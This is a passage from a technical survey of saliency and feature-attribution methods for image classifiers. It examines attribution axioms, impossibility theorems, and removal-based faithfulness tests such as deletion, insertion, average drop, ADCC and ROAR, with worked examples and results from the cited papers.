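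$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$

At (3, 1), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. LRP also treats the two networks differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom on the grounds that attributions might otherwise carry information about the architecture. This is a good reason if the user wants to know how the output depends on the input, but it is less convincing if the user wants to know how a particular network computed its output, since two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

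These axioms rule out some methods but still leave more than one. Sundararajan and colleagues also require linearity, meaning that the attributions for $a f_1 + b f_2$ are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$. A theorem they borrow from the economics of cost sharing singles out methods that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. But averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does this by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging each one's effect over all orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat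 subjective.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a further axiom, input invariance. They add a constant $m$ to every input and change the first layer's biases from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, which cancels the shift. The new network $f_2$ satisfies $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$, so the attributions should satisfy

$\phi(f_2, x + m) = \phi(f_1, x)$

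The function $f_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ has a score of 8 at (1, 5). Subtracting 1 from both inputs gives (0, 4), and adding 4 to the bias keeps the score at 8. The gradient is (3, 1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (3, 5) to (0, 4), so the first input now has an attribution of zero.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with pixels coded first from 0 to 1 and then from −1 to 0. Gradients and guided backprop gave identical maps for the two codings, but gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. When the pixels were shifted by a checkerboard pattern instead, the maps differed even with the black baseline, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

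Integrated gradients fails because a baseline of zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the method compares the digit with a different reference image each time. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a similar axiom in which the baseline shifts with the input. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because neither $x - x'$ nor the gradients along the path change. The experiment still matters in practice because users may leave the baseline at zero without checking how their software codes the pixels.

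Excitation backprop, as Zhang and colleagues use it, passes the shift test because the map stops at an intermediate layer and the two networks have the same activations from the first layer onwards.

### What excitation backprop conserves

Excitation backprop keeps the total probability at 1 from layer to layer, as *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) points out, unless the walk stops early. This doesn't satisfy completeness, because the total is 1 whatever the class score is. The equivalent form of LRP distributes the class score instead, so its map sums to that score.

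Even then, the credit can go to the wrong inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be activations in the layer where the map stops, so neither is negative. Two neurons above them compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the class score is $h_1 - h_2$. The $x_2$ terms cancel, so the score is $x_1$ and $x_2$ is a dummy.

At (1, 3) the score is 1. Excitation backprop ignores the negative weight on $h_2$, sends everything to $h_1$, and divides it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 3. The resulting map, (0.25, 0.75), adds up to exactly the class score, but three quarters of it lies on $x_2$, which has no effect on the score. A network that connects $x_1$ directly to the score computes the same function but gets the map (1, 0), so excitation backprop also violates implementation invariance.

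The map reflects a real step in the network's computation, since $x_2$ did excite $h_1$, but it will mislead a reader who takes it to show what the score depended on.

The contrastive version does better here. The dual unit's walk goes through $h_2$ to $x_2$ and gives (0, 1). Subtracting this and setting negative values to zero leaves (0.25, 0). This works only when the cancellation happens at the top of the network. If it happens one layer lower, inside a neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ that the class unit copies, the dual unit has no positive weight to follow, and the contrastive map is again (0.25, 0.75).

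### Axioms as experiments

Proofs apply to idealised methods, but users run approximations on large networks, so Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues tested axioms experimentally in *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022). They froze a network trained on ImageNet, started from an image of random noise, and optimised small patches of it until each patch had a chosen effect on the output.

One test of the dummy axiom uses two generated patches, one that raises the score of class A and another that raises the score of class B. The second, called the null patch, is penalised during generation for changing the score of A, whether or not the first patch is present. A map for class A should therefore leave the null patch blank.

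Two tests of class sensitivity use the same technique. In one, the image contains a patch for each of two classes, and the map should move from one patch to the other when the class being explained changes. In the other, the image contains a single patch that affects only one of the classes. A saturation test uses two patches, either of which is enough for the full score, and a good method should attribute the score to both.

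The table lists the methods from best to worst on the null patch. Lower is better in the first three score columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Null patch | Two classes, two patches | Two classes, one patch | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| IBA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
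| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Guided backprop | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by backpropagation, and FullGrad, which adds the contributions of the biases to the gradient's, did worst on the null patch. Extremal perturbations, the mask method of Fong and colleagues, did best. IBA, which adds noise to activations to find which ones the prediction depends on, also avoided the null patch. Extremal perturbations did worst on saturation because the method looks for the smallest sufficient region, and one patch is sufficient. Guided backprop scored high on saturation, but Khakzar and colleagues point out that a method can mark both patches simply because it marks everything.

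Integrated gradients provably gives a dummy input zero attribution, but the null patch is not a dummy in the axiom's sense, so the result does not contradict the proof. When Khakzar and colleagues replaced the whole patch with noise, the output changed by about 7% on average. Individual pixels in the patch may still matter, or may matter at other points along the path from the baseline. The experiment therefore tests a looser requirement than the axiom, though arguably one closer to what users expect.

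The ranking also depends on the layer at which a method is applied. When Khakzar and colleagues moved Grad-CAM++ from the last stage of a ResNet to the first, its null-patch score rose from 0.45 to 0.83. Some of Grad-CAM's success may come from explaining only the end of the network. Khakzar and colleagues did not test excitation backprop, but the cancellation example suggests its plain version could fail on null patches.

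### What completeness and linearity rule out

Axioms can also fail to deliver what users want from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who looks at an attribution and asks how the model would respond if one feature changed a little. Their theorem has these premises:

1. The method is complete. The baseline may be one image or a distribution of images, in which case $f(x')$ becomes an average.
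2. The method is linear in the sense that, if $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values that the question is about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.
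5. The user decides from the attribution alone.

It follows that no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the paper's terms, specificity is the chance of correctly accepting a hypothesis about the model, sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, and both are for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

and a coin flip already achieves equality.

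Two models that ignore $x_2$ show why. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input have $x_1 = 1$. Model A's score is $x_1$. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing 1 at $x_1 = 1$. Linearity separates out the part $f(x_1)$ of the score that depends on $x_1$, and completeness fixes its attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. But raising $x_1$ slightly from 1 raises A's score and lowers B's. A rule that predicts the direction of this change from the attribution alone must make the same prediction for both models, so any gain in accuracy on one is a loss on the other.

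The theorem covers whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, such as a loan approval, and whether a model is sensitive to a suspect feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. It applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, because both are complete and linear.

This result has several limits. The plain gradient answers the sensitivity question correctly if the change is small enough, and most methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model. The attribution is still correct as a measure of the change from the baseline, since both models' scores rose by 1. Users can also test the model by querying it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of 10 pixels, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This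 assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach won't produce a map of a whole photograph.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that are incomplete, including Grad-CAM and excitation backprop, but this is no point in their favour.

Trained networks may not exhibit the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to check. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each test concerned a single pixel and people usually read saliency maps by region. However, the theorem does extend to groups of features.

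*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, on ranking correlated features. Equally good models may rank such features in opposite orders, and then no ranking can match each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so retraining a network could change their order without making the old or new saliency map wrong.

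### The baseline as part of the explanation

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that many reported failures of attribution methods come from an unstated choice. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). Both are correct. The first divides the credit for switching on both inputs, and the second explains the effect of switching on $x_2$ when $x_1$ is already on. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline out or present their map as the single right one. They propose that researchers report the baseline along with details such as the exact output explained, the path and how features are removed.

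This view fits the disputes over input shifts and over Bilodeau's theorem, where the attribution is a correct answer to a different question from the one the user has in mind. Excitation backprop also has an unstated reference point. It multiplies by activations, so a neuron with zero activation gets no credit even if its inactivity affected the score.

But some choices are worse than others. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the natural baseline for photographs, because it contains no objects. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ then gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, so the map cannot show that the network relies on a cat's black fur, even if it does. Sarpong and Commey themselves call a zero baseline almost always wrong for images. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour they explain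 and how they summarise it. They argue that the only way to remove features consistently with the rules of probability is to average over values that are likely given the features that remain.

Disclosing a rule also can't help when the rule gives credit to an input that has no effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues state the excitation backprop rule in full, but the rule still assigns three quarters of the map to the dummy input in the cancellation example.

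## Removing the highlighted pixels and watching the prediction

An experimenter could catch that mistake without any axioms. Setting the dummy input to zero leaves the class score at 1, even though three quarters of the map lies on that input. Setting the other input to zero lowers the score to 0. Removal tests apply the same idea to photographs: the experimenter covers the parts that a map marks as important and records how the class score changes. These tests need no human labels and measure an effect on the network, so researchers usually present them as tests of faithfulness. The result depends a good deal on what replaces the pixels and how the experimenter turns the changes into a score.

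### From pixel flipping to deletion games

The developers of LRP started with pixel flipping on handwritten digits, ranking the pixels by relevance, flipping the most relevant ones first and watching the digit's score. A black or white pixel has only one possible replacement, but a colour pixel has millions. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the procedure to colour photographs and altered whole regions instead of single pixels. On three large collections of photographs, LRP ordered the regions better than gradient size or deconvolution did.

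They also explain why overlap with the object isn't enough to validate a map. A map that evenly covers a handwritten 3 overlaps it perfectly, but doesn't show that the missing stroke on the left helps distinguish it from an 8.

Bach and colleagues write the measure as an average fall in the score. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ removals, most relevant first, then

$A = \dfrac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \left( f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) \right)$

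and a higher $A$ is better.

Removal can also produce the map in the first place. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi search for a mask $m$ that is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it disappears. Write $f_c(x; m)$ for the class score of the masked image and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ for the sum of absolute values. Their deletion game looks for a small region whose loss destroys the prediction:

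$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(x; m)$

The preservation game looks for a small region that is enough to keep the prediction:

$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(x; m)$

In both games, $\lambda$ sets how heavily a larger region is penalized. For a picture of chocolate sauce, the deletion game marked the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then altered each by hand and found that the spoon affected the score more. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce apparently contain more spoons than jars.

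### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues defined two removal-based scores, deletion and insertion, that work for any map. For deletion, they remove pixels in order of importance, plot the class probability against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve. A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

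Suppose an image has four regions and a class score of 0.9. Removing them in the order given by map A takes the score through 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives the deletion area

$\dfrac{1}{4}\left( \dfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \dfrac{0}{2} \right) = 0.2625$

Map B ranks the regions in the opposite order. Its curve runs through 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and its area is 0.5125, larger than map A's, so map A is better. Map A also has the larger average fall $A$, 0.75 compared with 0.5 for map B.

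If insertion used the same grey canvas as deletion, we would need no new measurements here. Restoring regions in map A's order produces the same images, in reverse sequence, as deleting them in map B's order. Map A's insertion score would be 0.5125 and map B's would be 0.2625.

Petsiuk's group use a blurred background for insertion but set deleted pixels to a constant value. On a plain background, the classifier can mistake an inserted oval patch of image for a balloon, and blurring makes this less likely by avoiding sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

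Their results on ImageNet compare RISE with three other methods:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE scored best in all four comparisons, though its lead on deletion was small. It needed 8,000 masked copies of each image on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16.

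Both scores use only the ranking of the pixels. A map that gives four regions the values 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 (with tiny differences to break the ties) gets the same scores as one that gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 in the same order. A reader would draw quite different conclusions from the two maps.

### Average drop and Grad-CAM++

Another kind of score does use the map's values. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiply the image by the map, so that bright areas of the map stay visible and dark areas turn black. Let $Y_i$ be the class score for image $i$ and $O_i$ the score for its masked version. Then

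$\text{average drop} = \dfrac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \dfrac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop, and smaller drops are better. Average increase is the percentage of images for which $O_i > Y_i$, and higher is better. The rationale is that hiding a distracting background should sometimes make the network more confident.

They devised these scores to test Grad-CAM++, a change to how Grad-CAM weights its channels. Suppose three channels detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, with a gradient of 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller detections fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and gives each remaining one its own coefficient. With $x_{ku}$ and $g_{ku}$ again standing for the activation and gradient of channel $k$ at position $u$, its weights are

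$w_k = \sum_u \alpha_{ku}\, (g_{ku})_+, \qquad \alpha_{ku} = \dfrac{1}{2 + g_{ku} \sum_v x_{kv}}$

If the activations are also 1 at those positions, the three weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

On ImageNet with VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.84%, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and an average increase of 17.05%, compared with 13.42%. On VOC07, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM had the higher increase (21.43% against 18.96%). The Grad-CAM++ paper nevertheless describes the VOC07 results as further support for its method.

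Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found that the special coefficients hardly matter because the second term in the denominator is usually small in a real network. For one picture on VGG16, that term lay mostly between −0.2 and 0.15, so the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. If the coefficients are all close to one half, the weights are again roughly proportional to the size of the detection, and the problem in the 15, 4 and 2 example returns. Occasionally the denominator is close to zero and the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude. The most extreme value over 10,000 images was about −1.4 million.

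They also dispute the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$.

To find out where the improvement came from, Lerma and Lucas compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, and positive-gradient Grad-CAM, which sets negative gradients to zero. For each pair of methods, they took the ratio of the class probabilities for the masked images and computed its geometric mean over 4,219 images. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by a factor of 1.24, and positive-gradient Grad-CAM beat it by a factor of 1.16. Grad-CAM++ beat positive-gradient Grad-CAM by a factor of only 1.06, or 1.01 when all the methods used gradients of the probability instead of the raw score. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the negative gradients.

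That change also tends to enlarge the map, because no channel can subtract from another's contribution. A larger map hides less of the image, which by itself can lower the average drop.

### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, took this weakness to its limit. Their Fake-CAM map is 1 everywhere except for the top-left pixel, which is 0. It explains nothing, but the masked image is almost identical to the original, so the class score barely moves. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in per cent:

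| Method | Average drop | Average increase | Deletion | Insertion | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 | 43.99 | 75.86 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 | 42.05 | 78.14 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks tested. The paper reports that it also beat the real methods on average increase on every network, but the paper's figures show Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM's average increase is probably close to 50% because blacking out one corner pixel raises the score about as often as it lowers it.

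Deletion clearly exposes Fake-CAM because the map's tied pixel values give no useful order for removing pixels. Insertion is less reliable. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.70% on insertion, well above Grad-CAM's 19.56%.

The complexity column, in effect the map's average brightness, helps explain the success of Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50 its maps were about twice as bright as Grad-CAM's, so they showed more of the image. That doesn't account for its whole lead, because it also did better on deletion and insertion, which ignore brightness. But *Abs-CAM* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM++ lost to Grad-CAM on both of those scores, while narrowly beating it on average drop and increase.

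### Scores that replaced average drop

Poppi's group proposed ADCC, which combines average drop with complexity and a third quantity, coherency. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map computed from the masked image. ADCC is their harmonic mean:

$\text{ADCC} = 3 \left( \dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{drop}} \right)^{-1}$

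One very bad component lowers the whole score, so Fake-CAM scores almost zero. Grad-CAM++ also loses its advantage over Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and scores worse than Grad-CAM on both ResNeXt networks, but it keeps a large advantage on VGG-16.

A slightly less obvious fake also scores well on ADCC. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. The masked image is a dimmer copy of the original, which a network can usually still recognise. If dimming lowers the class score by 10%, the drop is 0.1, the complexity is 0.5 and the coherency is 1, because the method returns the same map for any image. ADCC is then 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 73%, which is close to the scores of real methods.

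They replace the drop with ROAD, which removes pixels in both orders and blends the gaps into their surroundings. The resulting score, ARCC, was low for all their fakes. They also ran ten attribution methods on artificial images where the location of the evidence was known, and checked which scores agreed best with the known answer. Average drop agreed least, both on their own images and on another artificial dataset. ARCC agreed best on their own images and about as well as ROAD on the other dataset. Their images contain some very small shapes, which may favour a score that penalises large maps.

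Average gain takes a simpler approach. It measures how much the masked image raises the class score, as a share of the room left for improvement:

$\text{average gain} = \dfrac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \dfrac{\max(0,\, O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$

A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is a gain of 50%. Fake-CAM often produces a rise, but one so small that its gain is practically zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prefer average gain for this reason in *SL-CBM*. They study concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts such as "horn" and then classify the image from those scores. One older model of this kind had an average drop of 0.63%, an average increase of 46.17% and an average gain of 0.65%, a profile very similar to Fake-CAM's. Their own model had a worse drop, 3.68%, but a gain of 13.58%. The two models differ in more than their maps, so the comparison is weak evidence of which map is more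 faithful.

Average gain scores a fall in the network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, because both count as zero gain. It also rewards an explanation for raising confidence above its level on the original photograph, even when there was good reason for that level to be low. Researchers have mostly reported the new scores alongside the old ones. For example, *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a way of enlarging coarse feature grids, reports average drop, increase, gain and ADCC.

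### Why deletion and insertion favour different maps

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, introduced a perturbation method based on HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence, and compared it with RISE and other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. On ResNet50, the more accurate version of their method beat RISE on deletion (0.105 to 0.114, lower is better) but lost on insertion (0.481 to 0.554, higher is better). The deletion and insertion rankings differed more on EfficientNet, where integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.078) but an insertion score of only 0.248. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from masked images, was among the worst on deletion (0.164) and second best on insertion (0.367).

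Novello's group suggest that this happens because the two tests have different starting points. Deletion starts from the full image, so a map does well if it picks out a few crucial spots sharply. Insertion starts with almost nothing, so a more spread-out map helps by adding useful secondary evidence. RISE's maps are more spread out than theirs, which fits the results.

There is also a logical reason for the disagreement, which would remain even if both tests used the same canvas. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each made up of a head region and a body region, and the network gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if at least one dog is complete and 0 otherwise. The quickest way to destroy the prediction is to remove both heads, and the quickest way to build it is to restore one whole dog:

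| Order of importance | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads, then both bodies | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| One whole dog, then the other | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The first map scores best on deletion and the second on insertion, and no single pixel order scores best on both. The first map identifies the pixels the network cannot do without, while the second identifies pixels that are enough for its prediction. Fong and Vedaldi had drawn the same distinction between their deletion and preservation games.

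Insertion scores from different papers are also hard to compare. When Novello's group reran RISE on ResNet50, its deletion score was close to the original (0.114 against 0.1076), but its insertion score was far lower (0.554 against 0.7267). A different starting image may be the cause, since Petsiuk's group noted that starting from a blurred image raises every method's score.

### Optimising the score that judges the map

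Some methods do well on removal tests because they build their maps using much the same operation. RISE, for example, covers random parts of the image and records the class score. Score-CAM weights each channel by how much the class score rises when the channel masks the image, which is very close to what average drop measures. It had the best average drop of the real methods on nearly every network that Poppi's group tested.

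*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) automates the process with SyCAM, a program that searches for a channel-weight formula that does well on a score the user chooses, such as average drop, deletion or insertion. Someone still has to choose the score, although the paper presents the method as a way to eliminate human bias. A search for the lowest average drop would tend towards maps that hide as little of the image as possible, as Fake-CAM's do.

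If an explanation is defined as the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, a method should use optimisation to search for that region. But the search can instead produce a mask that lowers the class score by adding patterns that disrupt the network. Fong and Vedaldi saw this in early versions of their deletion game. One mask added elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky without deleting the pole that the network had recognised. This problem is part of the wider objection that covered-up photographs are unlike the network's training images.

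To fix this, they shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search and made it smooth and coarse. They then tested the masks for 5,000 images under conditions the search had not used, simplifying each mask to a plain shape and replacing the pixels inside it with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class score fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. This is better evidence than a good score on the quantity the method optimised, though all the checks used the same network.

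### Removal results for excitation backprop

Excitation backprop is missing from most of these comparisons. Petsiuk's group include it in their pointing-game results but not in their deletion and insertion results, and Poppi's and Novello's groups leave it out. The early LRP results are no substitute, because the LRP rules Samek and colleagues tested keep negative contributions, while excitation backprop ignores them.

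Fong and Vedaldi report one direct test. For a picture of a truck, the contrastive map highlighted the back bumper. When they blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on their own mask lowered it sharply. This is weak evidence against the contrastive map, because they chose the example themselves and a box only roughly matches a heatmap. The probability of "truck" can also rise because the blur removes evidence for another class.

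Plain excitation backprop gives nearly the same map for every class, but it could still do well on larger deletion tests because most deletion tests explain only the top class. In a picture of one dog, covering the dog will lower the dog score whichever class the map was meant to explain. A fairer test would use pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, and check that removing the region highlighted for "cat" lowers the cat score more than the dog score.

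The contrastive version sets all negative values to zero, which leaves large parts of the map tied at zero, so the order in which those pixels are removed depends on the software. Its small highlighted regions would also tend to produce a high average drop, because multiplying the image by the map would black out most of the picture.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Researchers now run the same tests on newer networks such as vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let them exchange information. The experimenter can therefore remove the same units that the network works with. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) did this on photographs of birds, using a grid of 14 by 14 patches. They masked the patches in steps of 5%, once starting with the most salient and once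 with the least salient, and filled the gaps with the median colour of the training images.

Kibria and Lafond compared networks that had first learned to write captions with networks that had learned only to classify. The first group lost confidence faster when the salient patches were removed, which Kibria and Lafond interpreted as a difference in what the networks had learned. But a removal score depends on both the map and the network, so the result could also mean that the maps fit one kind of network better, or that one kind is more sensitive to missing patches.

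A vision-language model answers in text, so it has no single class score to watch. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the likelihood the model assigns to its original answer as pixels are removed. It rescales the average log-likelihood so that a blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 100. On captions for COCO photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71 with Saliency-R1's maps and to 86 with Grad-CAM's. Removing the top 30% lowered it to 50 and 78, respectively.

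Insertion worked less well when only a few pixels had been added. On OpenPSG, another of the paper's datasets, adding the top 5% of pixels to a blank canvas gave a negative score for all seven methods, which means the model gave its answer a lower probability than it did with no picture. The few scattered fragments apparently misled the model more than they helped.

Gong and colleagues then train the model itself, rewarding answers whose saliency maps put a larger share of their heat inside boxes that people drew around the relevant evidence. The energy-based pointing game uses the same share as a test. Because the training rewards a high share, a high share afterwards is no longer independent evidence that the model relies on the right parts of the picture. The reward did not use deletion or insertion, so running those tests again on the trained model would be a more independent check.

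## Removal tests and images unlike the training data

Removal tests cover pixels, which takes information away from an image and also leaves grey patches or scattered dots unlike anything in the training photographs. Either change can lower the network's score. The experimenter sees only the combined fall, so a removal test by itself can't show how much of it comes from the lost information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified only 0.5% of these images correctly, compared with 76.68% of the intact ones. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So at most 13 of the 76 points that the first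 network lost came from missing information, and the rest came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

### Unfamiliar images favour some maps over others

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) found that unfamiliarity lowers the class score more for some maps than for others, which can make comparisons between maps unfair. The study removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in the order given by six explanation methods, and also in random order. At first, random removal lowered the score faster than removal guided by Grad-CAM. The gradient, guided backprop and deconvolution did best throughout. All three pick out isolated pixels, as random removal does, while Grad-CAM and excitation backprop pick out connected areas.

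To separate the effect of the pixels' location from that of their isolation, Wang and Wang removed pixels at random from among those Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random removal, and the advantage was largest when about half of the chosen pixels were gone. Both location and isolation therefore matter. Excitation backprop's poor result here is weak evidence about its faithfulness, because the test puts smooth maps at a disadvantage.

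In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 ways of filling the gaps, and found that the ranking of the methods also depended on the fill-in. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. With zeros as the fill-in, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score. Adding uniform noise instead makes the plain gradient optimal. The earlier example $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5) shows why. Setting an input to zero changes the score by 3 for the first input and 5 for the second, while adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5.

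The insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far out-of-distribution. Picard's group measured how far out-of-distribution each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Insertion starts from a far out-of-distribution image, so it gives higher scores to maps that quickly restore something the network recognises. By contrast, about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly familiar images.

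An ideal fill-in would remove all the information and still leave an image that resembles the training data. None of those tested did both, and the ones that removed more information produced images less like the training data. Generative models, which fill the gap with realistic content, don't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator would replace removed snow with more snow, leaving the evidence in place, and would fill the gap with snow even when the test removed the dog. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the network's last hidden layer close to zero, and use its pixels as the fill-in. This balanced removing information and keeping the image familiar better than the other fill-ins did, although each network needs its own image.

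### ROAR

Hooker's group proposed to remove the unfamiliarity by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in the map's favour.

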